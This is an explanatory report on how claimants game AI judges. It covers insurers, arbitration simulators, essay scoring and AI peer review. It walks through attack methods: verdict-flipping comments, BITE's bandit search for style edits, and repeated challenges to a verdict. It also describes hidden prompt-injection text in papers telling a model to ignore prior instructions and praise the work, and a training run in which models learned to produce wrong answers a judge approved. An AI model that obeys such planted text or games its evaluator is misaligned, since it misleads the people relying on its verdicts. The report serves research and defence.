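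*LLMs Cannot Reliably Judge (Yet?)* (2025) introduces RobustJudge, a program that automatically tests LLM judges with 15 kinds of attack and eight defences. Attacks that combined several techniques often succeeded, and no defence was best on robustness, accuracy and cost together. The researchers also used RobustJudge to test a commercial judging service on Alibaba's PAI platform, where they found previously unreported vulnerabilities and reported them to the team that runs it.

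### Information about the verdict's consequences

A judge may also become more lenient if it is told what a harsh verdict will lead to. In *Context Over Content*, Gupta, Nair and colleagues (2026) had three open-weight models judge 1,520 AI responses, mostly for safety. Each model judged every response four times, for a total of 18,240 judgments. One set of instructions was neutral. The other three warned that low scores would lead to the assessed AI's retraining, that low scores would lead to its shutdown, or that high scores would lead to its release to millions of users.

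The largest shift was on subtly harmful responses. A version of DeepSeek-R1 rated 33.1% of them unsafe under neutral instructions and 23.3% when the instructions said high scores would lead to release. Gupta and colleagues report average shifts towards leniency of 2.2 to 3.5 percentage points on the two safety benchmarks, but the detailed results in their appendix average 0.3 to 2.6 points. On a third benchmark, of general quality, all three judges scored refusals more harshly. The evidence for a general leniency effect is therefore weak, though the effect may be real for borderline cases.

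DeepSeek-R1 writes out its reasoning before it answers. A keyword search of 4,560 of these reasoning traces found no mention of the consequences, so an operator who read them would probably not have noticed the shift.

It is unclear whether claimants could use this quirk. The sentence about consequences was in the judge's instructions, which the operator writes, and it was about what would happen to an AI model. The experiment did not test statements from claimants, such as a patient's letter describing what a denial would mean for her.

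### Changing the verdict without changing the facts

Many of the results above are hard to interpret, because extra text that changes a judge's verdict may have contained a good reason to change it. The experiment in *Same Facts, Different Decision* (Wang, Chi and Jiang, 2026) avoids this problem, and it is the best evidence so far on gaming a judge as distinct from giving it better evidence.

Jev was given 300 questions of three kinds: yes/no questions, multiple-choice questions about a long story, and ratings of how positive a review is. For each of 216 questions that Jev had answered correctly, an LLM then wrote short comments in favour of a wrong answer. Jev saw these next to the original record, labelled as coming from outside. A comment could reinterpret a fact already in the record, add a step of reasoning, suggest a different reading of the criterion, or make a wrong answer look better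 supported. A second LLM, which did not know the right answer, threw out any comment that added a fact, contradicted the record, rewrote the question, told Jev what to answer or claimed authority. The right answer stayed the same because the facts and the question did, so any change in Jev's answer was a mistake.

The comments flipped 75 of the 216 verdicts, or 34.7%. A different model checked the successful comments and found no violation in 65 cases, which gives a stricter rate of 30.1%. Asking the same question again with no comments changed only 1.4% of the answers, and so did adding a neutral note. Of the 75 successful attacks, 72 worked in all five repeat trials. Two graduate students examined 30 of the successful comments without knowing which method had produced them, and they never both saw a new fact in the same comment.

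For comparison, Wang and colleagues ran an earlier attack, JevOut, which flipped 125 of 221 correct verdicts. But 99 of those successes relied on newly invented facts, and only 24 passed the same check. Most of JevOut's success therefore came from what would be called fraud if a claimant did it, so its raw success rate is a poor measure of how easily Jev can be gamed.

The attack worked best on questions that left the most to judgment. The rate of flips that passed the check was 59.7% for the questions about stories, 17.6% for the yes/no questions and 15.5% for the ratings. Suggesting a different reading of the criterion was the most effective approach and accounted for 62% of the flips that took a single comment. An insurer that asks its AI whether a scan is "medically necessary" may therefore be more exposed to this attack than one that asks whether the patient has had six weeks of physiotherapy.

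The attack also works without arguing over a criterion, a tactic that could be considered ordinary advocacy and that arguably changes the question. On a subset of 58 questions, it flipped 15 verdicts without that tactic and 20 with it. A more serious limitation is that the experiment covered only attacks on correct verdicts. Similar comments might also correct some of Jev's mistakes, and an operator that ignored all argument would then lose those corrections. The experiment also included no large LLM judge. The attack flipped 47% to 67% of correct verdicts on five smaller decision models, so Jev was the most resistant of the six.

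### Why average agreement says little about gaming

According to Al Masoud and colleagues, LLM judges are usually evaluated by how closely their judgments match people's. An operator worried about gaming needs to know the false positive rate instead, which is the share of submissions that should be rejected but are accepted.

Suppose that people have checked 1,000 insurance claims and found 900 valid and 100 invalid. An LLM judge approves 880 of the valid claims and 30 of the invalid ones. It agrees with the people on 95% of claims, but its false positive rate is 30%. Now suppose that an exploit gets every invalid claim approved. Agreement falls only to 88%, while the false positive rate rises to 100%. If the insurer keeps testing the judge on claims from before anyone knew the exploit, neither rate will change in its tests.

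*A Four-Axis Trustworthiness Benchmark for LLM-as-Judge in Principle-Based Regulation* (2026) compares six methods of checking whether a text complies with a regulatory principle. On ordinary texts for one principle, the LLM judge was right 96% of the time, among the best of the six. On texts written to look compliant, the ranking reversed.

A low false positive rate isn't enough either, since a judge can get one by rejecting nearly everything. Li, Huang and colleagues (2026) found in *Same Attack, Different Judge* that Jev resisted attacks on a content moderation task better than the LLM judges did, but flagged 27% of harmless requests, while the LLM judges flagged 9% to 17%. (In moderation, these wrongly flagged requests are the false positives, because "positive" usually means a flagged item.) The equivalent error for an insurer is turning down valid claims.

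### Whether newer judges resist better

Newer large models are much better at ignoring embedded instructions. Extended reasoning makes judges less sensitive to the order of two answers. On one of Subramanian's benchmarks, swapping the order changed 29.3% of Haiku 5.5's verdicts and 9.7% of GPT-5.6's when they judged without reasoning, but at most 2.6% of the verdicts of any judge that reasoned first.

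There is less sign of progress against text that looks like a normal part of a submission. Fake citations still worked on Opus 5.5 with reasoning. Li and colleagues tested GPT-6 Astra, which is newer than GPT-5.6, on harmful requests that it had blocked. Adding a sentence that gave the request a more innocent purpose got 56% of them through, about the same as the 54% for GPT-5.6 Sol, so the newer model was no stricter on this test. They point out that letting such a message through is not necessarily a mistake, because the added sentence changes what the user is asking for.

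The difference between the two kinds of attack makes sense. An honest submission doesn't need a note telling the judge how to grade, so developers can train a model to distrust such notes. But honest submissions do contain citations, reasons and arguments, and a judge that distrusted all of them would be useless.

### From test sets to paid claims

None of these experiments involved a claimant with money at stake, and most used questions from public benchmarks. Real claimants might be better at exploiting these weaknesses, because a firm that earns money from every approval could afford to use a stronger model. When Wang and colleagues replaced the small model that wrote their comments with a stronger one, the share of verdicts flipped after checking rose from 34% to 58% on a subset of the questions.

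Real claimants also face obstacles that the researchers did not. Jev returned a probability or a score after every attempt, which the researchers used to find better comments, whereas an insurer may answer only yes or no after several weeks. A claimant can lose an account or face prosecution, and a person may review the verdict before any payment. The measured flip rates are therefore best read as estimates of Δp for someone who already has a working exploit, leaving out the operator's other checks.

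### Comparing LLM judges with people

People have similar weaknesses. Describing the same choice in a different but equivalent way can change what they choose, which psychologists call a framing effect. Wang and colleagues cite research on this effect but did not test whether their comments would have misled human judges as often as they misled Jev.

Suttle and Lillis compared their LLM judges with people on a small scale. Two law graduates read 180 pairs of arguments, each pair for the same side of the same case, and said which argument was more likely to persuade a judge. Both preferred GPT-5.1's arguments most often, as the LLM judges did. But the LLM judges consistently ranked GPT-4o last, and neither graduate did. The LLM judges may have been responding to something the graduates did not value.

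The two graduates agreed on only 100 of the 180 pairs. Their kappa was 0.116, far lower than Pearson's raters had when labelling templates. Two people who disagree this much can't establish what lawyers in general find persuasive, but their disagreement fits the idea that what persuades one human judge may not persuade another.

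## How claimants find a weakness: practice runs, feedback and repeated attempts

The measured flip rates don't account for the work of finding an exploit. A claimant can look for one by submitting something, noting the verdict, then repeatedly changing one thing and resubmitting. When an irrelevant change improves the verdict, the claimant can try it on other submissions to see whether it works there too.

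Most of K, the search cost in the payoff formula, comes from repeating this loop. That cost depends on the price of each trial, how much the claimant learns from each answer, and whether the claimant can practise on the real adjudicator or only on a substitute that may behave differently.

### What a trial costs and what it reveals

Suppose a billing company wants to know whether a phrase raises an insurer's approval rate on doubtful claims from 40% to 50%. The insurer answers only yes or no, and the company can file each claim only once, so it has to compare claims that contain the phrase with claims that don't. Chance differences between the two groups can hide the effect. To have an 80% chance of detecting it by the usual statistical standard, the company needs nearly 400 claims in each group. A large company files that many anyway, so the experiment adds little beyond staff time and the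 risk of a penalty, but a small clinic might need years to file enough claims.

With a private copy of the insurer's judge, the company could run the same claim twice, once with the phrase and once without. If the phrase changes the verdict on one claim in ten, testing 30 claims this way gives a 96% chance of seeing at least one change. If the copy also returns a probability of approval, testing a single claim may be informative, because a rise from 30% to 42% suggests that the phrase helps even though the verdict is still no.

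Waiting also slows claimants down, because they need each answer before they can decide what to change next. If each answer takes three weeks, 25 rounds take about 17 months, and the insurer may have replaced its model by then. An operator can also charge for every attempt, as the makers of Freysa did when they set up the AI agent to guard a cash prize.

### The AI Arbitrator, step by step

In arbitration, the American Arbitration Association (AAA) offers both an AI adjudicator and a practice version of it. The association trained its AI Arbitrator on past construction awards and refined it with examples that experts had labelled, according to the American Arbitration Association's *AAA-ICDR® AI Arbitrator Now Available for Documents-Only Construction Cases* (2025). A case goes through these steps:

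1. Both parties agree to use the service. They file position statements, evidence and the legal authorities they rely on.
2. The AI summarises the claims, exhibits and law, and the parties correct any mistakes.
3. The AI summarises the whole case, with a timeline and a list of key issues. The parties can comment on this for the human arbitrator.
4. The AI summarises the key issues again for the arbitrator, who edits the summaries. It then analyses each issue, and the arbitrator comments on the analysis.
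5. The AI drafts an award, which the arbitrator revises as needed and issues.

At the second and third steps, the parties learn how the AI has read their papers. A contractor might notice that the summary leaves out a delay the other side caused and use the step as intended, by asking for a correction. But the parties never see the draft award, so a contractor who loses can't tell whether the AI's draft also went against them or the arbitrator changed the outcome. Each attempt also requires a real dispute and an opponent who consents, so live cases are a poor way to search for quirks in the AI.

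The service began in November 2025 with construction cases only, and the American Arbitration Association has since added commercial ones. Before that expansion, claims could not exceed $25,000, according to the National Law Review. On the figures used earlier for the billing company, an exploit that adds ten percentage points to the chance of winning a $25,000 claim is worth $2,485 per case. A $20,000 search would pay for itself on the ninth case, or on the first if practice runs cut the search cost to $2,000.

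The National Law Review names disputes between insurers and health-care providers as the next planned area, because there are many of them and each is worth relatively little. A hospital group with hundreds of these disputes would have a financial reason to search for weaknesses. The law firm Troutman expects companies with recurring disputes to run pilots and track the results. They would have legitimate commercial reasons for doing so, but the records would also help anyone looking for patterns in the verdicts.

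### The Resolution Simulator

The American Arbitration Association (2026) announced the practice version, the Resolution Simulator, on March 4, 2026. It uses the same reasoning and analysis as the AI Arbitrator, but one party can run it alone, before filing anything. That party uploads the arguments and evidence for both sides, corrects the AI's list of issues, and receives an analysis of each issue along with a simulated decision. No human arbitrator takes part, and the decision is not binding. The association's *Resolution Simulator* page listed an August launch. The simulator covers documents-only commercial and construction disputes, but not international cases or disputes between insurers and health-care providers.

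The user therefore sees a kind of issue-by-issue analysis that the parties to a real case never see. Suppose a contractor claims $20,000 for extra work and the building's owner replies that the contractor gave notice too late. The simulator rejects the claim because of the late notice. The contractor might now accept an offer of $5,000 rather than pay to pursue a claim it expects to lose. If the owner runs the same case and gets the same answer, the two may settle quickly. The AAA gives this as the tool's purpose, and it is a good one, since many disputes drag on because each side overestimates its chances.

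The contractor's lawyer could also keep using the simulator. She might find an email that proves the notice was on time, which would improve the substance of the case, or move that email to the first page, which would improve its presentation. But she might also try twenty wordings of the same argument and file whichever one wins in the simulation. If the wordings were equally clear and stated the same facts, the simulator would have helped her find a quirk. The AAA offers the tool for "testing strategies", and the law firm Dechert advises practitioners to consider using a simulator to test the AI Arbitrator's capabilities. Neither is recommending gaming, but a lawyer who is honestly testing a strategy may still end up with a wording that works for no good reason.

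It would be hard to let people use a simulator to settle disputes while preventing them from using it to find weaknesses. A simulator helps people settle only if its decisions resemble real ones, and the closer the resemblance, the more likely it is that a quirk found in practice will work in the real case. A user who finds a quirk still has to guess what the other side will submit, the other side can rehearse too, and a human arbitrator reviews the draft before it becomes an award.

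No public report describes anyone using the simulator to find a quirk, or winning an AI Arbitrator case by exploiting one. The tool is new and arbitration awards are often confidential, so the lack of reports is only weak evidence that it hasn't happened.

### How much the human arbitrator protects

If an exploit produces a favourable draft, the arbitrator may still correct it. Gorer (2026), in *AI Arbitration*, worries that automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's conclusion even when it contains errors, could lead arbitrators to miss mistakes. Mello and colleagues have much the same worry about insurers' medical reviewers. The AAA replies that the arbitrator remains responsible for every award. That is true, but it doesn't establish how often arbitrators will notice a mistake.

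A Canadian case shows that an arbitrator's signature does not guarantee that anyone checked the reasoning. In April 2026 the Quebec Superior Court set aside an award because the arbitrator had relied on AI. Mayer Brown's *Canadian Court Annuls Arbitral Award for Delegation to AI* (2026) calls it the first publicly reported annulment of its kind. The arbitrator was not using the AAA's service, and the fault was his own. Neither party exploited the AI.

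A residential care provider sought about C$1,225,000 in back payments from a public health authority, according to Wolters Kluwer's *ARIHQ v Santé Québec*. The arbitrator dismissed the claim because the notice of disagreement missed a 90-day deadline. According to the law firm Gowling WLG, he supported his reasoning only with three court cases, an academic article and an arbitral award, none of which existed, and a real tribunal decision that did not support his point. A court concluded that he had probably handed the decision to an AI tool and failed to check the result. It ordered the parties to choose a new arbitrator.

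The care provider also argued that the award got the law on time limits wrong, but the court rejected this, partly because an arbitrator's error of law is not a ground for annulment. So if an exploit led an AI to a wrong draft and the arbitrator adopted it, the loser could not have the award annulled in Quebec just by showing that it was wrong. The loser would have to show that the arbitrator had handed over the decision, which the fake citations proved in this case. Simson (2026), in *AI Use In Arbitration Faces Red-Line Questions*, asks how anyone could tell without such obvious errors, and an award that resulted from an exploit might cite only real cases.

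The judgment does not forbid arbitrators from using AI. In the extracts Sookman (2026) translated, the court says that minor use, or use on a less important issue, could lead to a different result. Parties who choose the AI Arbitrator have also agreed to an AI draft in advance, so they would find it harder to complain that they expected the arbitrator to write every word.

### An automated search for style quirks

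A person can make repeated attempts by hand, but software can make them faster. *Turning Bias into Bugs* (Yang, Hooi and colleagues, 2026) introduces BITE, a program that searches for changes of style that raise an LLM judge's score. BITE needs only the judge's scores, not access to its internal workings. A helper model applies eight kinds of edit, such as making an answer longer or changing its tone, and is instructed not to change the meaning.

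In each round BITE picks one of the best answers found so far, chooses an edit, has the helper model apply it and sends the result to the judge. It measures how well the edit worked by the change in the score, updates its estimates and repeats the process, up to 25 times.

Choosing the edit is what computer scientists call a bandit problem, after the slot machines known as one-armed bandits. A gambler with several machines has to divide the available plays between the machine that has paid best so far and machines that might turn out to be better. In BITE the machines are edits, and the best one may depend on the text. For each edit b, the program calculates

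x<sup>T</sup>θ<sub>b</sub> + α√(x<sup>T</sup>A<sub>b</sub><sup>−1</sup>x)

and picks the edit with the highest total. Here x is a list of numbers that represents the question and the current answer, and θ<sub>b</sub> holds what the program has learned about the edit, so the first term is the predicted gain. A<sub>b</sub> is a record of the texts on which the program has tried the edit. The square root is large when it has rarely tried the edit on similar texts, and α sets how much weight to give to this uncertainty. With α = 1, an edit with a predicted gain of 0.3 and an uncertainty of 0.1 scores 0.4. An edit with a predicted gain of 0.1 and an uncertainty of 0.5 scores 0.6, so BITE tries that one first.

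On questions from chatbot benchmarks, BITE raised scores by 1 to 2 points on a 9-point scale. It succeeded on more than 65% of answers, where success meant any increase over the original score. Some of those successes may be noise, because a search that keeps the best of 25 scores will keep some that are high by chance.

Yang and colleagues also tested BITE on AI reviewers of research papers. For comparison, they ran one search that repeatedly rewrote the paper only for clarity and another that chose among BITE's edits at random.

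| Judge | Original score | Repeated rewriting | Random edits | BITE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | 5.67 | 6.84 | 7.31 | 7.63 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 5.28 | 6.59 | 7.18 | 7.44 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 7.90 | 8.17 | 8.34 | 8.38 |
| o3-mini | 7.43 | 7.53 | 7.53 | 7.67 |
| Qwen3 235B | 6.01 | 6.37 | 6.43 | 6.50 |

The gains were about 2 points for two of the judges and less than half a point for the other three. Random edits achieved more than 80% of BITE's gain on every judge except o3-mini. A claimant who can see a score each time can therefore get most of the gain without a clever algorithm, by trying a variety of changes and keeping whatever scores best.

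Some of these gains may be legitimate, since rewriting a paper for clarity can make it better. An automated check rated most of BITE's edited benchmark answers as more than 90% similar in meaning to the originals, but the edits could still have added small points of substance. All five judges date from 2024 or 2025, and newer ones may respond differently.

### Practising on a substitute

Few insurers or test companies offer a simulator, so a claimant may have to practise on some other language model. Yang and colleagues took answers that BITE had optimised for one judge and tested them on the other judges. Most of the successes did not carry over. All five judges tended to reward length and italics. Gemini and Qwen also rewarded special characters, but o3-mini and DeepSeek penalised them, so someone who practised on Gemini could lose marks with o3-mini.

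Answers optimised for Qwen did comparatively well with other judges, but answers optimised for other judges rarely worked on Qwen. Yang and colleagues suggest that developers trained other models on text from Qwen, so those models picked up its preferences. If this guess is right, a claimant would do best to practise on a model whose output helped train the real judge.

An imperfect substitute can still save money. If a claimant has 100 candidate phrases and uses the substitute to narrow them to five, only those five need expensive trials on the real adjudicator. A claimant needs no substitute if the operator publishes its model and exact prompt.

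### Finding a quirk without looking for one

In one experiment, researchers trained Qwen3 language models on school maths problems, using an LLM judge's approval as the reward. The judge had no answer key. During training, the share of answers it approved rose from 72% to 94%. The researchers checked the answers against the correct ones and found that accuracy stayed at 20%. By the end, at least 74% of the answers were both wrong and approved.

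Nobody had told the models to deceive the judge. Training made them more likely to give answers the judge approved, and the judge approved wrong answers that looked right. The researchers got similar results without any training by having a model produce many answers to programming and competition maths problems and keeping those the judge rated highest.

A clinic could do the same thing by accident. It might ask an AI tool for twenty versions of a letter to an insurer, have another model rate them and send the top-rated one. Or a billing company might keep using whichever templates get claims approved. Either might end up with an exploit while its staff sincerely believed they had found a clearer way to explain the patient's condition, so an operator that looked only for bad intentions would miss it.

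The wrong maths answers transferred between judges far better than BITE's style edits did. They also worked on judges from other model families, and a strict panel of three judges still accepted 55% of them. A likely explanation is that models favour different formatting but accept similar solutions as plausible. When the judge had to commit to its own answer before using the one it was judging, its approval rate for wrong answers fell from 71.9% to 1.2%. This supports the explanation, but the remedy suits questions with a definite answer that the judge can work out for itself, unlike whether a patient's back hurts.

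### Asking the judge to reconsider

A claimant who has lost may be able to challenge the verdict without changing the submission. *Stability vs. Manipulability* (Dutta and Moharir, 2026) tested this with two older models, GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini, which each chose the better answer in 100 pairs. When the researchers repeated the question, only 2 of the 200 verdicts changed, and a neutral request to reconsider changed none. But when they argued for the rejected answer, the models reversed 49% of their verdicts. The most effective approach, claiming that outside experts disagreed, reversed 74%.

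An appeal should overturn wrong verdicts and leave correct ones alone. In this test, the judges reversed 54% of the verdicts that human raters disagreed with and 45% of those the raters agreed with, so the judges were only slightly more likely to reverse a verdict when the raters disagreed with it. Because most of the original verdicts matched the human ratings, 64% of the reversals that the researchers could check overturned a verdict the raters agreed with.

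The 49% figure may be too high for appeals in general. In a second test, Dutta and Moharir chose which answer to argue for regardless of the judge's verdict, so about half of the challenges supported the verdict. The judges reversed 19.4% of their verdicts, and they moved away from the answer argued for about as often as towards it. If arguing against a verdict had still worked 49% of the time, the judges would have reversed more verdicts and shifted clearly towards the answers argued for. They seem to have been reacting partly to the challenge itself, whichever answer it supported. That may be enough for a claimant who has already lost, since any reversal is an improvement.

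The parties to an AAA case don't have this opportunity, because they comment before the AI analyses the issues and never discuss the draft with it. Elsewhere, a claimant might be able to challenge a verdict more than once. Dutta and Moharir challenged 59 verdicts three times in a row. After the first challenge, 10.2% of the verdicts differed from the original. This rose to 39.0% after the second and fell to 18.6% after the third, because some verdicts had changed back. In all, 27 of the 59 changed at least once, and a claimant who could stop as soon as the verdict was favourable would have kept that verdict.

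## How exploits spread: test coaching and hidden instructions in papers

Once one claimant has found an exploit, others can buy it, as candidates do when they pay a coaching school for an essay template, or copy it from someone who has used it openly. A seller earns more the longer an exploit keeps working, and so has some reason to limit who gets it, while people who copy from each other have less reason to do so.

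Exploits spread through paid coaching and free copying, and the two overlap because much of what coaches sell is also free on the web. The Pearson Test of English is mostly an example of a market for exploits, while the hidden instructions that some researchers put in their papers are an example of an exploit anyone can copy.

### From nonsense essays to templates

People were fooling essay-scoring software before PTE templates became a problem. In 2014 Les Perelman, a former director of writing at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, built the BABEL generator with a group of students. Perelman wanted to discredit machine scoring. The program turned up to three keywords into a grammatical but meaningless essay full of long words, and commercial scoring engines gave these essays high marks. It was little use to candidates because they couldn't run it in an exam room. Test operators could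 also use it to generate as many examples as they needed to train a detector. By 2018 researchers at ETS, which runs the rival TOEFL English test, had published a way to flag BABEL essays.

A template does a similar job but is short enough for a candidate to memorize. Hughes and Clesham reproduce one that opens with "In this burgeoning epoch of science and technology" and leaves four blanks for the topic in its first paragraph. The topic is followed by "have" in the first sentence and "has" in the second, so one of the verbs is wrong whatever the topic is.

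Candidates also use templates for speaking tasks. In one PTE task, the candidate looks at a picture or chart for 25 seconds and then describes it for 40. Using one template, the candidate praises the picture, lists three colours and three numbers, and ends by calling the picture very informative. Some candidates choose the colours and numbers before seeing the picture. Hughes and Clesham add that such an answer doesn't score especially well, but people memorised it anyway.

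In *Test-takers have a say*, ten interviewees described essay templates for AI-scored tests and eight described them for tests scored by people, so machine scoring isn't the only reason templates exist. Candidates use them mostly because the stakes are high. Australia counts PTE scores towards permanent residence, and a 2020 Pearson-funded study concluded that the high scores required push learners towards any strategy they think will work, whether or not it improves their English.

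PTE templates range from cheap to expensive. A search for "PTE templates" turns up forums, influencers and preparation companies, according to Samant and colleagues. The tutor who writes TOEFL Resources says some students pay celebrity coaches high fees for personalised templates. The coaches don't publish these templates or give them to later students, so Pearson can't find them by searching the web.

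### How Pearson detects a template

Pearson's software began adjusting scores for memorised answers in 2022, after more than five years of research. The company first needed a collection of known templates. For essays, software compared many real answers and extracted recurring passages. Researchers then checked that the collection contained distinctive text and not just ordinary connecting phrases. They could trace every template to a preparation website or a forum.

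Samant and colleagues describe a detector that cuts each template in such a collection into shorter pieces, because candidates mix parts of several templates. It then moves through the essay a few words at a time, looking for near matches with those pieces and with the wording of the question. It measures closeness by Levenshtein distance, the number of insertions, deletions and substitutions needed to turn one piece of text into another. A candidate who misspells "colossal" is therefore still likely to produce a match.

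Suppose an essay has 250 words, of which 190 match pieces of templates and another 25 repeat the question. That leaves 35 words, or 14%, that the candidate probably wrote unaided. The detector calculates the number and percentage of words outside the templates, outside the question, and outside both. A random forest, which combines the votes of many decision trees, uses these six figures to classify the essay as heavily templated or not. Samant and colleagues trained it on 213 essays that experts had labelled, and tested it on another 106.

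| Experts' label | Flagged by the detector | Not flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Heavily templated | 32 | 23 |
| Little or some templating | 0 | 51 |

Precision, the share of flagged essays that the experts also considered heavily templated, was 100%. Recall, the share of heavily templated essays that the detector flagged, was 32 out of 55, or 58.2%. A common way to combine the two is the F1 score:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

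The F1 score here is 0.736, where 1 would be perfect. F1 weights the two kinds of error equally, but Pearson has good reason to treat wrong flags as worse. A missed template gives one candidate a better score than they earned, while a wrong flag could give an honest candidate zero for the essay. Pearson chose a cautious threshold and accepted that many templated essays would get through. The lack of wrong flags is reassuring, but only 51 essays could have produced one, so the true rate could still be as high as about 6%.

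In a larger check reported by Hughes and Clesham, two raters and the software each judged 2,000 essays. The raters agreed on 1,530, including 16 that only the software flagged. Pearson reread those 16, found a lot of known template text in all of them, and concluded that the software had been right. That is plausible, because raters often miss templates they haven't seen before. But whoever reread the essays knew that the software had flagged them. The calculation also leaves out the 470 essays on which the raters disagreed, which are likely to include the hardest cases.

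### Why the detector goes out of date

After Pearson released its first detector, the share of answers it flagged fell steadily. Pearson suspected that candidates had switched to new templates rather than given them up, and recent answers and social media confirmed this. Influencers were telling their followers that the "algorithm had changed" and that the PTE had banned templates. Each later release of the detector sharply raised the detection rate, which then fell again over the following months as coaches changed their advice.

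The detector is quicker to update than a model trained directly on the words of the essays, which would tend to learn the old templates and miss new ones. Its six figures measure overlap with a list of templates, so adding a new template to the list improves detection without new labelled essays. Pearson still has to find each new template first, and it retrains the model from time to time.

Coaches' advice also changed in a way that Pearson welcomed. In more videos, coaches now warn that a template alone will not earn a high score, and tell candidates to address the question, put more than single words in the gaps and check their grammar. A candidate who follows all of this is partly learning to write an essay. The detector has increased the effort of gaming the test relative to studying, which is what an evaluator should aim for under Kleinberg and Raghavan's model.

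ETS found a way to detect copied speech without a list of templates. *AutoSSD* (Fauss, Hao and colleagues, 2026) describes software that transcribes spoken answers and compares every answer with every other. With 10,000 candidates, that is about 50 million pairs per question. Human experts review only the pairs that exceed the threshold on three different measures of similarity. The software also groups linked pairs into clusters, which can show where a template is circulating.

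In TOEFL tests from November 2022 to March 2023, experts cancelled all or part of a score for 29% to 64% of the flagged pairs, depending on the type of question. The 29% was so low largely because candidates repeated the wording of the question, which ETS later learned to filter out. These figures are much lower than Pearson's 100%, but ETS deliberately set its thresholds to catch more cases, because a person checks before any candidate loses a score. Fauss and colleagues can't say how many recited answers the software missed, because nobody reviewed the pairs it didn't flag.

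A personalised template evades both systems, because Pearson won't find it on the web and comparing candidates reveals a template only when at least two of them use it. A coach who sells each template only once can therefore charge for some protection from being caught as well as for the text. Buyers lose that protection if they pass the template on to friends.

Operators can also change the task. Pearson announced in July 2025 that it would add two speaking tasks four weeks later, along with the scoring that combines AI and human experts. Candidates respond to an everyday situation in one task and summarise a group discussion in the other. Hughes and Clesham had called for tasks that are harder to prepare for with memorised text, but predicted that motivated candidates would eventually learn to game any new task. Pearson has not published figures on whether the new tasks have reduced the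 use of templates.

### Hidden instructions in research papers

Authors who submit a paper to a conference are also claimants, because acceptance helps them get jobs and funding. Their AI adjudicator is often unofficial. A reviewer gives the paper to a chatbot and submits what it writes, sometimes against the conference's rules. Pangram, a company that detects AI-written text, estimated that AI fully wrote 21% of the reviews for ICLR 2026, a leading machine-learning conference (cited in Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2026, *Gaming AI-Assisted Peer Reviews Poses New Risks to the Scientific Community*). If those reviews were spread randomly, a paper with three reviewers would have about an even chance of getting at least one.

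This gives authors a reason to try prompt injection. In November 2024 Jonathan Lorraine, a research scientist at the chip company Nvidia, suggested on social media that authors getting harsh reviews from AI could hide guidance for the model in their papers. Smithsonian magazine's *Some Researchers Are Hiding Secret Messages in Their Papers* describes a paper posted that December with an instruction in white text at the end of the abstract, and another from January 2025 with one in its results section. Both instructions include the same nine words, which tell the model to ignore its previous instructions and give only a positive review. The match suggests that one author copied the other or that both used the same source, but it isn't proof, because the first half had long been a stock phrase for this kind of attack.

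In July 2025 Nikkei Asia reported finding hidden instructions in 17 papers, whose lead authors came from 14 institutions in eight countries. Ten days later, Nature reported that it had independently found 18 such papers, with authors from 44 institutions in 11 countries. Most or all of the papers were in computer science. *Hidden Prompts in Manuscripts Exploit AI-Assisted Peer Review* (Lin, 2025) examined 18 manuscripts and identified four types of hidden prompt. Some prompts simply demanded praise, while others gave the model a detailed framework for its review, so at least some authors had done more than copy a sentence.

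Some of those who used or defended the practice called it a trap. A professor at Waseda University in Japan who co-wrote one of the papers told Nikkei Asia that the text was there to counter "lazy reviewers" who use AI. The complaint is fair, since a reviewer who relies on a chatbot hasn't done the job. But Lin rejects the defence because the instructions consistently favoured the authors. Asking for a good review helps an author most when the reviewer isn't caught, and an author who only wanted to catch such reviewers could have asked the model to include an odd but harmless phrase.

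In August 2025, a month after the Nikkei Asia report, ICLR published a policy for its 2026 meeting that classed hidden instructions in papers as an attempt to manipulate review. CVPR, a computer vision conference, classed them the same way for its 2026 meeting, and its guidelines allow it to reject a paper outright for including them.

Some organisers then began using hidden text themselves. ICML 2026, another large machine-learning conference, added hidden instructions to every submitted paper, telling any AI model to include certain phrases in its review. A review containing those phrases was evidence that the reviewer had used AI. The Transmitter's *Scientists decry conference's use of hidden prompts to snare AI peer reviews* (2026) reports that the method identified hundreds of reviewers who had used AI when they weren't supposed to. ICML also rejected just under 500 papers, about 2%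 of submissions, over violations of its policy on AI in reviewing. Nihar Shah, who led the effort, said he had hardly ever seen such strong support for a measure in peer review.

NeurIPS, a third conference in the field, did the same in 2026, and some reviewers objected. Sören Auer, a computer scientist in Hannover, saw the hidden text because he sometimes converts papers to Word files. He recommended rejecting the first paper because he thought its authors had planted the text, then withdrew the recommendation when he found hidden text in a second paper. Sara Atito, a researcher at the University of Surrey, found the same instruction in all four papers she reviewed. The trap becomes less useful as more people learn about it. NeurIPS declined to discuss the details for that reason, but The Transmitter had already printed two of the phrases.

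### How much hidden instructions can gain

In July 2025 it was unclear whether the instructions worked. Sahoo, Prasad and colleagues (2025), in *When Reject Turns into Accept*, tested this on 13 language models. They collected 200 documents: 125 papers that ICLR 2025 had rejected, 45 that it had accepted and 30 blank conference templates with no scientific content. They added 15 kinds of hidden text to these documents. The models scored each document from 0 to 5 on seven criteria, for a maximum of 35 points. The researchers tested the five commercial models on only 50 of the documents to save money.

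The results depended heavily on the model. The most effective kinds of text raised the average score given by Mistral Small, an open model with 22 billion parameters, by almost 14 points, enough to move a paper from "reject" to "weak accept" on the researchers' scale. Gemma 3, which is slightly larger, was about as vulnerable. Scores from Qwen3, which is larger still, hardly changed, with average changes ranging from a fall of 0.8 points to a rise of 2.3. Most of the attacks had almost no effect on GPT-5, while the most effective ones raised scores from the smaller GPT-5 mini by up to about 1.8 points.

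Some attacks backfired. Hidden claims that other people approved of the paper lowered Falcon 3's scores by an average of 4.1 points. Tulu 3's scores rose by about 7.2 points under many quite different attacks, so the model may have been reacting to the presence of strange text rather than its content. The averages are hard to apply to real papers because the blank templates made up 15% of the documents for the open models and 30% for the commercial ones.

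An author who copied a hidden instruction into a paper in 2025 was therefore taking a gamble. The instruction could affect the review a lot if the reviewer used a weak model, but probably little if the reviewer used one of the best. It would also stay in the paper, where anyone could find it. Subramanian's later tests, in which notes to the evaluator flipped few verdicts by large models, suggest that the odds of success have since worsened.

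### Rewording the abstract

Li and colleagues tested a method that leaves no such evidence. They used a language model to rewrite only the abstract, which on average made up about 3.5% of a conference paper's text. In each of five rounds, the program produced four new versions, had an AI reviewer score each one six times, and kept the best if it beat the current version. A typical run produced 20 versions and 120 reviews, took about five minutes, and cost about $1 for a ten-page paper.

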